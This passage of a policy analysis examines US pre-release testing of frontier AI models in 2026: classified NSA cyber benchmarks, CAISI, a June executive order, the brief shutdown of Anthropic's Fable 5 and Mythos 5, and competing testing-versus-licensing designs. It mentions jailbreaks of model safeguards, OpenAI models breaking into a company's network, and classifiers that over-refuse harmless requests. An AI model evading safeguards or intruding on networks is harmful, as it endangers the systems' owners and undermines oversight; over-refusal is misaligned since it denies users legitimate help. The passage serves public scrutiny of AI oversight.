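The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that under a classified standard, developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the standard. Foreign companies may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign networks and may want some vulnerabilities to stay unpatched.

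Secret tests are also harder to correct. Because AISI published its results, Epoch AI could work out that some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos and therefore underestimated the final version. If the NSA tested the wrong version or gave a model too little computing time, few people outside the government could notice. The outside check on the NSA's work that Mingyan Liu proposed for the Federation of American Scientists would partly fix this.

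Secrecy also makes it hard to know how voluntary the system is. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). VandeHei reports that the NSA has occasionally slowed unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several," and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime." The article does not name the models or explain what was wrong with them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were sound.

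Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. CAISI keeps the tasks in some of its own tests private but publishes what the tests measure and how it scores them. When CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said it should publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with." The NSA could publish what it measures and how it scores the results for most hacking skills, and keep the full details secret for tests involving encryption and unpatched vulnerabilities.

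### Is a high score a reason to hold a model back?

A model that finds vulnerabilities for criminals can also find them for the people who maintain the software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos and similar models did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch vulnerabilities, with stricter protections against misuse (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Keeping every high-scoring model off the market would take such tools away from defenders.

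Existing tests measure little of this benefit. Of the roughly 15 benchmarks that Epoch AI combined, only one explicitly measures defense. Officials who looked only at the combined score would learn almost nothing about how useful a model was to anyone but attackers.

OpenAI's wide release of GPT-5.5 without a cyber catastrophe does not show that Anthropic was too cautious, because the Mythos that Anthropic's partners received was much better at developing exploits. Safeguards also matter. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its protections, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked.

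### Giving defenders a head start

Supporters of testing reply that the government does not have to choose between releasing a model and banning it. Withers suggests a phased release, similar to Fist's "pre-deployment hardening," in which the people responsible for critical software use a powerful model first. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes Project Glasswing as this kind of "differential access" program. The June order similarly provides for early access for "trusted partners" after the government has had access. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models.

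Under this plan, a model's high score on the test is a reason to give defenders time. Anthropic started Glasswing based on its own assessment, so early access does not always require a government tester. A government tester would be more useful when a developer underestimated its model or preferred not to wait.

Defenders' head start may be short. Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones once, came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Cheaper American models are also improving, as Johnson (2026) describes in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. Defenders have longer to prepare for the most difficult attacks. NIST reports that Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

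Defenders need this time to install patches as well as write them. Once a company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. Withers says this has typically taken days or weeks. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this skill, since it gives the model both the flawed program and its patch. A high score therefore suggests that hospitals and utilities that update slowly could be in more danger just after a patch is published than before.

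A head start also protects less if different models find different flaws. Defenders who use the strongest model first can repair the flaws it finds, but attackers with weaker models could still find and exploit ones it missed. Withers calls it an open question whether models differ in this way and recommends that evaluators test it.

The June order has no public criteria for choosing which companies get early access, and Ropes & Gray warns that this could give some firms a competitive advantage. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. Those criteria would need to cover the small volunteer teams that maintain much of the open-source code larger companies depend on.

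## What happened when federal testing grew in 2026?

Advocates of federal testing predict that officials will respond more sensibly to a dangerous model if they have their own test results. The events of 2026 are a partial check on that prediction. Between May and August, the government signed testing agreements with three more developers, ordered a classified test of hacking ability, forced two models off the market, and wrote but did not publish rules for reviewing new models.

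### From two agreements to five

CAISI's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the change of administration, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more duties. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the plan and the commerce secretary's instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

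The announcement came a day after reports that the administration might require clearance of new models before release. Rasser recounts that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that month that the White House was studying a security review, which he compared to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Also in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, Transformer reports.

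The new agreements show that the leading American developers will let the government test unreleased models without a law requiring it. The agreements did not settle what would happen if a test went badly, because CAISI still had no power to delay a release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the NSA's classified test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

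Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development counted as a "covered frontier model," give the government up to 30 days' access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the 30 days run before a developer releases the model to those partners, not before the public release. If a developer gives a model to the government on September 1, to its partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the public waits two months, although the government's review took only one. A 30-day review just before public release would cause a shorter delay,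 but with the earlier review the partners can use the second month to repair their software.

The order gave the think tanks much of what they wanted, but it doesn't mention CAISI, the office they preferred. It gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The benchmarks cover only cyber operations, so the order sets up no test for biological or chemical dangers.

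The order's promise not to create licensing limits only what agencies can do under that one section, and a later clause preserves any authority they already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those authorities ten days after the president signed the order.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defense. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

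Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

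At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The letter required a license to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the secrecy of the government's AI rules. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

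Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. It says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model the company tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

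This is the right comparison because it addresses how much the jailbroken model added to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the government has published no evidence of its own.

The government's motives are also in dispute. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, so some observers suspected retaliation. The public record is consistent with retaliation, real alarm about the jailbreak, or both.

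### The legal challenge and the return of the models

The likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China. It had never sent one as broad as this, which covered every foreign national.

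It is unclear whether the act applies to a chatbot. Rasser, citing a *Harvard Law Review* analysis, notes that when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. On June 23 an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. It argued that no statute authorized the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Legion also told the court that losing access was threatening its survival.

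Meanwhile, Anthropic and the government were negotiating in private. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognize Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

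According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the Commerce Department acted, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Lutnick did not mention test results in his public explanation. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

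The shutdown had drawbacks for competition with China, the think tanks' other main concern. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3, five Democratic senators warned that customers may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict whether an American one will stay available. They noted that one Chinese AI developer's stock price had roughly doubled after the June 12 order. A stock can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched.

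The other example concerns safeguards that block too much. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. A classifier that blocks a larger number of harmless requests can cause the same problem.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan "at the request of the US government," according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner describes these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

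| Model | Restriction | Basis | Length | Known part played by federal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Off for everyone | Export-control letter | 18 days | CAISI tested the safeguards, according to Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | Off for everyone, then limited to selected US organizations | Export-control letter | 14 days until partial return, 18 until controls ended | No published result |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited to selected partners | Government request | 12 days until reported approval | No published result |

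Both interventions came before the voluntary framework, which the agencies had until August 1 to design. They are therefore better evidence of how officials acted without a settled process than of how the planned one would work.

### The framework and the accord

On July 14 the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a program to collect reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, as the June order had requested. The announcement did not name the participating companies. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on the rule of law, says the program appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share such information. That law lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and as of September 2026 Congress had extended it only for short periods.

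An unnamed White House official told reporters on August 3 that the agencies had finished the testing framework on time. The official declined to describe its contents, saying that the framework was unclassified but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The White House reviewed its AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Sources told Axios that employees of the chipmaker Nvidia took part in meetings and that participants discussed open-source models, but did not say what came of those discussions (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

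Protect Democracy requested the framework's text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October the framework was still private. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain's AISI tested Fable 5 before release, and such a ban could prevent it from doing the same with other American models.

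The White House Accord of September 29 relies on private auditors instead. The six companies that signed it have until December 31 to hire them and to form internal safety teams. An auditor who reviews a company's controls can learn whether its staff follow proper procedures. Such a review doesn't measure whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, so the audits could not replace CAISI's tests. As of early December, there was no record by which to judge the audits.

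### Did the government tell CAISI to stop publishing?

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the report. Transformer later reported the restriction as fact.

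CAISI's later publications show that the pause was incomplete. In July it published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which included scores for several American models, and then its joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing research, and NIST's later draft on uplift explains methods but reports no results. Officials most likely restricted publication but made exceptions, at least for work on Chinese models.

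Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised an early objection in a June 26 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two agencies to work together. Budd pointed out that CAISI's public findings about DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models, which a classified report could not have done.

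### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The government needs to keep some information secret besides the tests themselves. Developers will hesitate to hand over unreleased models unless the government protects their trade secrets, and the June order requires this protection. Publishing the details of a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers.

None of these reasons justifies hiding the whole framework. Protect Democracy is asking for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The government could redact a company's secrets and still release most of this.

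Keeping the rules private makes it hard for a company outside the program to learn how to join or why officials left it out. It also makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the public would have no published criteria for judging the decision.

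OpenAI published a technical report on its models' July break-in within about six weeks, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research released their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy argues that private researchers working on such failures cannot find out whether the government's review tests for the same failures, so their work may duplicate or conflict with federal requirements.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compares AI with banking, where outside auditors know how the government defines a violation. But bank examiners keep much of what they learn about individual banks confidential, so the comparison supports publishing the rules more than publishing every test result.

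### Did test results change any release?

Government testing has improved safeguards. CAISI and AISI tested Anthropic's jailbreak defenses before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen them. This modest success did not require the power to stop a release.

Cases in which a federal test determined whether the public could use a model are much harder to find. Amazon's report, not a CAISI test, set off the June shutdown. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House intervened, but according to Transformer, CAISI was only "peripherally involved" in the decisions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help restore Anthropic's models.

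CAISI's tests of Fable's safeguards come closest to an exception. The tests may have reassured officials enough to lift the controls, but the only public account of them comes from Anthropic, and it does not say how much they influenced the decision. The unnamed models that VandeHei says the administration rejected may also be exceptions.

Senior officials acted on a competitor's private report within about a day, which counts against the claim that officials make better decisions when they have their own evidence. Advocates can fairly reply that they had asked for a well-funded center with direct access to decision-makers, which CAISI was not.

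Decisions may have improved after August, when officials had a finished framework to follow. Without the framework or the test results, outsiders cannot tell.

### Did voluntary testing become licensing?

Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. On this account, the June 12 order showed that the government was able and willing to take a model away from its users. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 when officials asked and waited for approval before the broad launch. The August framework then made such reviews routine. Companies can still refuse in theory, but they have seen what the government can do to them. The private intelligence firm Stratfor described the same shift in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published on the day the controls ended.

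The first answer to this argument is that the June order explicitly disclaims licensing, and no published rule makes it illegal to release a model that the government has not reviewed. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models after their release, in response to a specific report, and lifted the restriction in 18 days. That looks more like an emergency remedy than a license. The public record also doesn't show that Anthropic had refused a test. The company lost access to its own product even though it had worked with the government on Fable's safeguards for weeks.

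That last fact weakens Conner's claim that the administration was punishing a company for not complying, at least on testing. It also gives other companies little reason to think cooperation will protect them, so they may agree to later requests out of caution. Altman called the limited launch "bad news," which suggests OpenAI would not have chosen it freely.

The word "licensing" fits the three models from June to different degrees. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a license to give foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI had no known legal duty to hold back GPT-5.6, but it waited for permission anyway. For models released since August, the claim that testing amounts to licensing is plausible but unproven, because neither Conner nor anyone else outside the program can read the rules.

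An ordinary licensing system would treat companies better in some ways. A drug company can read the standard it must meet, submit evidence and challenge a refusal in court. The five senators asked the administration what notice, deadlines and appeals an AI developer would get, and which laws allowed officials to demand changes to a model.

Many of the administration's critics would accept letting the government restrict dangerous models. Conner would let the executive branch do so temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. On the day it switched off its models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

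## Can the government test models without licensing them?

The government can test models without licensing them. CAISI already tests unreleased models and has no power over their release. Advocates disagree about whether testing alone is enough. Some proposals would only give the government better information, while others would let officials keep a model off the market. One plan starts out voluntary but includes a fallback strict enough to count as licensing.

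### Five designs

Alstott's 2023 proposal, modeled on the review of rocket launches, is the strictest because the government could hold back a model that failed its assessment. Alstott expected checks during training to save companies money, because problems cost less to fix early. But Alstott did not say in the testimony who would assess the models, how long an assessment could take, or where a company could appeal.

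In their 2025 CNAS report, Egan, Michaels and Withers propose keeping testing voluntary while officials prepare a mandate in case companies stop cooperating. Officials would first work out which existing laws could force a company to share information. One possibility is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president study an industry and subpoena information from it for national defense. The government did 17 such studies between 2018 and 2024. When President Biden used the law in 2023 to make AI developers report on their models, critics objected that he was stretching it into peacetime regulation. The law's main powers had expired by November 2025.

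The report's backup plan for testing is stricter. Developers could not release a model with dangerous capabilities until they had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

IFP's May 2026 paper focuses on what CAISI needs to do its job. IFP wants the center to test open and proprietary models, both American and foreign, and to keep testing them as they change. The center would rely on agreements with developers to test proprietary models, and the paper proposes no new legal duty to submit a model.

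Rasser's 2026 plan would create a permanent agency whose powers increase with the severity of the problem. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could set conditions on its release, limit access and require better records of its use. If a model had a high-risk capability and people could bypass its safeguards, the agency could impose temporary restrictions and require a fix. An acute threat would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

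OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation of a model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Khan concludes that this "mandatory" evaluation would be closer to "advisory."

| Design | Coverage | Must developers submit? | What testers examine | Deadline | Who can stop a release | Court review |
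|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alstott | Frontier models, perhaps those above 10^26 training operations | Yes | Threats to national security, from before training until release | None given | The government, until the developer fixes the problem | Not mentioned |
| CNAS, voluntary stage | Frontier developers, no fixed threshold | No | Dangerous capabilities | None given | Only the developer | Not mentioned |
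| CNAS, backup mandate | Models with dangerous capabilities | Yes | Capabilities and safeguards | None given | Probably the government | Not mentioned |
| IFP | Open and proprietary models, American and foreign | No | Weapons, cyber operations, backdoors and general ability | None given | Only the developer | Not mentioned |
| Rasser | Frontier models that raise national-security questions, no fixed threshold | Yes | Security risks and plans to reduce them | 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency | The new agency, temporarily | Yes |
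| OpenAI | The most capable models, no fixed threshold | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | Set by law, length not given | Only the developer | Not mentioned |

Under IFP's plan, OpenAI's blueprint and the voluntary stage of the CNAS plan, the government would test models without licensing them, because developers could release their models whatever the testers found. Alstott's proposal includes licensing, since a model that failed the assessment would need official approval to go ahead. The CNAS backup plan probably does too, because developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate, and somebody would have to decide whether they had. The report does not say who, but a government official who made that decision would be issuing a license.

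Rasser's plan is harder to classify. It resembles American merger review, in which large companies must tell the government about a planned merger and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless the government acts. Antitrust officials generally have to ask a court to block a merger, but Rasser's agency could issue a temporary order itself. Rasser does not say what happens if the ordinary 30-day review runs late. The rule that orders lapse when officials miss a deadline suggests that the developer could then release its model, but Congress would have to make this clear.

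### Which developers would have to take part?

All of these writers want to spare small developers, and the simplest way is to set a threshold based on computing power. For most language models, the number of operations used in training is roughly

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes about 10^26 operations, the threshold Alstott suggested. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, that training costs about $140 million. A university laboratory or a start-up that adapts somebody else's model would spend far less and fall below the line.

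This kind of threshold is also easy to apply because a developer can calculate before training whether the rules will cover its model, and officials can check the calculation without testing the model. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes an industry body to regulate developers under government supervision, would set the initial threshold at 10^26 operations because only a handful of models on the market exceed it.

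But the computing power used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. DeepSeek reported that V3, one of the models that surprised Washington in the winter of 2024–25, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Specialized biological design tools can also fall far below the threshold.

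A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations this year would need 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push more small developers above it, including some with harmless models. A developer could also stay under the threshold by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

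A capability threshold, like the classified one in the June 2026 executive order, measures the danger more directly. It would cover only dangerous models, whatever the size of the company that built them. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold for testing, and the developer may not know until the model is nearly finished. The result also depends on which tests officials choose and how much computing power they give the model.

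The two methods would work better together than alone. The government could use computing power to decide which developers must submit to a few days of automated tests, then use the results to decide which models get a full review. Thomas proposes something similar over a longer period, with a capability test eventually replacing the computing threshold. Officials could also designate individual companies that had plainly organized themselves to avoid the rules. A very efficient model could still escape notice until after its release.

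Large developers have a reason to influence the threshold, since a low one would impose costs on new competitors. Thomas would therefore let the government supervisor set it, with the industry body only giving advice. Khan warns that the audits and evaluations OpenAI's blueprint would require could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up on the verge of building a frontier model. The effect would depend on the threshold and on who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither.

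### A jailbreak found two weeks before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on June 15 and run it only on its own computers. On June 1, a government tester finds a jailbreak that gets the model to help grow a dangerous virus. The company thinks a reliable fix will take until June 22, but it would rather launch on time and fix the model afterward.

Under IFP's plan, CAISI would tell the company its findings and could warn health and security agencies. The company could then delay the launch, limit access or go ahead on June 15. CAISI would have no power to stop the launch, though other officials might still turn to an unrelated law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

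The voluntary stage of the CNAS plan would begin the same way, but officials would also have a playbook listing their legal options. Those options might not help much. They could use the Defense Production Act to get more information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions, applies only to an emergency that comes largely from abroad, so it is a poor fit for an American company launching a product at home. If Congress had already passed the backup mandate, the company would have to wait at least until it had made the repair and shown that it worked.

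Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend a repair. The company could still launch on June 15, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain why it had gone ahead. Publishing the findings would inform customers, but too much detail about an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers. The blueprint lets companies redact their own safety reports for security reasons but does not specify how this would work for CAISI's findings. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could launch without penalty even though a tester had already found the problem.

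Alstott's proposal would hold the model back. If the company finished its repair on June 22 and the assessors took two weeks to test it, the launch would move to July 6. If they found another jailbreak, the launch would move again. The proposal sets no limit on how long these delays could continue.

Rasser's 30-day review would have started by May 16, so the agency would be about halfway through. If the agency judged the biological capability to be high-risk and an independent evaluator confirmed the finding, the agency could restrict access while the company made the repair. On June 15 the company might release the model only to vetted researchers, then launch it publicly after June 22 if the repair worked. The company could challenge the restriction in court.

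If the agency considered the threat acute, it could start an emergency review on June 1, issue a temporary order by June 4 and explain its decision in writing within 30 days. Rasser says 72 hours would be enough because the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had. His argument is reasonable for checking whether a jailbreak works, but less convincing for measuring how much the model helps someone make a weapon, which can take a trial lasting months. The agency would need at least a rough estimate of that help to choose between a patch and a ban on public release, so in practice it would have to rely on benchmarks and expert judgment.

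The choice is harder if the company plans to publish the model's parameters, because it could not fix other people's copies afterward. Under the IFP and OpenAI plans, the company could publish anyway. Rasser's agency could delay publication, but if officials missed a deadline and the order lapsed, the company could publish and nobody could undo it. For open-weight models with serious biological capabilities, letting such an order lapse automatically is probably too risky.

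### Does a test need consequences?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation insists in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that standards be mandatory and that government agencies punish developers who fail to deal with serious risks. On this view, the company in the example has little reason to delay its launch if CAISI can only advise it. Transformer similarly complains that neither the companies nor other federal agencies currently have any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

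Experience in other industries gives this objection some support. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), RAND researchers examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that systems with weak enforcement were less effective at getting companies to comply. Of the options they considered for AI, they expected government-enforced standards to provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden on companies, and voluntary cooperation to provide the least security but impose the lightest burden. However, the study is about protecting AI companies from theft and sabotage rather than testing what models can do, and its ratings are the researchers' judgments.

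Supporters of advisory testing can reply that companies often fix the problems testers find, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak defenses. A warning from the testers also lets hospitals prepare for attacks and DNA suppliers tighten their checks, whether or not the developer delays its launch.

OpenAI's blueprint adds some pressure on developers by keeping them liable for severe harm and barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized evaluation. But the purchasing rule, as written, requires only an evaluation, so a model with a bad result might still qualify.

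Liability is a weak deterrent for the worst dangers. A pandemic could cost more than any AI company is worth, so the developer could never pay for all the damage. Khan adds that neither a lawsuit nor a published warning can undo a catastrophe. Advisory testing is therefore a reasonable way to deal with ordinary jailbreaks, but if a model could help somebody start a pandemic, somebody needs the power to delay its release.

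### Does a test with consequences become a license?

Once officials have that power, critics can say that the government is licensing AI. Conner has already said this about the administration's informal reviews. Some supporters of testing accept the comparison. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, describes a system in which CAISI would act as a "filter," deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

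But Rasser's plan leaves the burden of proof with the government. If the waiting period ended without a finding against its model, a company could probably go ahead, whereas an applicant for a license would have to keep waiting for approval.

These differences would matter a great deal to a company whose model the agency had reviewed without finding anything wrong, because it could release the model on a known date without asking permission. They would matter less to the company in the example, which would face a restriction either way. Thirty days is also a long time for a start-up that is running out of money. The critics are right that Rasser's plan is a serious restriction, but calling it a "license" is misleading.

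A voluntary system can also become a licensing system later. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American securities brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, which the Council on Foreign Relations published that month, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States. This would be licensing if they also had to pass the tests.

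Some developers would accept that. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In this respect, Anthropic's plan is closer to Alstott's than to OpenAI's.

### What should happen when the testers run late?

Deadlines protect developers from slow officials, but they can also allow untested models onto the market. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each review takes a team 30 days, and three companies submit models on the same day. The third review cannot start until a team finishes, so it ends on day 60. If companies may release their models after 30 days, the third company can release its model without a government test. Leading developers often launch competing models within weeks of each other, so this could happen even if CAISI had enough staff for an average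 month.

Automatic permission might also lead a developer that expected a bad result to submit its model when CAISI was busiest, or to hand over an early version and change it later.

Khan would replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, a single 30-day extension would give CAISI enough time to test the third model. To prevent abuse by either side, the law could start the clock only when testers had a working copy of the version the company planned to release, and could require officials to run a short set of automated tests before asking for more time. The delay would still burden developers, but it would last at most 60 days, so they could plan for it. Alstott's proposal sets no limit, so an understaffed office could block a model by never testing it.

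### Could the companies or the president control the testers?

An agency that regulates a few powerful companies may end up serving their interests, a problem known as capture. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its testing methods together with developers, who have much of the expertise. Khan warns that companies could then influence what counts as dangerous, even if CAISI formally wrote the standards. CAISI also has to hire people from the companies it tests, and some of them will want to go back. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders check them and leaving the final decision to the public body. Employees would need to stay out of cases involving former employers and wait before returning to industry.

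Company funding for testing creates another conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to credit-rating agencies taking payment from the issuers of the bonds they rated, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. For example, they suggest pairing RAND, for its national-security expertise, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

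Nguyen and colleagues would also put a company's funding and its promise of access to models into one multiyear agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This addresses a real weakness of voluntary testing, since a company unhappy with its results could otherwise stop sharing its models. The proposal is less clear about who would pay the evaluators. RAND, whose researchers helped make the case for testing, would gain work from this arrangement.

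They also want the new body to certify a company's testing process and monitor its models continuously, because a certificate for one version may mean little after an update. The body would have to state openly that its early results were provisional. This admission would make it harder to justify blocking a release, since a court might ask why officials had stopped a product based on a test they did not fully trust.

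Rasser answers the capture objection by pointing to June 2026, when a competitor's private report led to the shutdown of Anthropic's models. Rasser argues that an agency with published rules carries "strictly less" risk of capture than that. This claim is too strong, because the June order lasted 18 days, while a captured agency could favor the same companies for decades. But Rasser's safeguards would make capture less likely. They include public funding instead of industry fees, several competing evaluators, outside audits by the Government Accountability Office and an expiration date that would force Congress to reconsider the agency.

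Rasser also relies on fixed terms to protect the agency's leaders from political pressure. Thomas points out that, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. If so, fixed terms offer little protection.

Thomas would instead give much of the work to a private body like FINRA, whose board the president could not remove. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new independent member would need majority support from both groups. A charge on computing providers would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. The administration was considering a similar idea in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would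 report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

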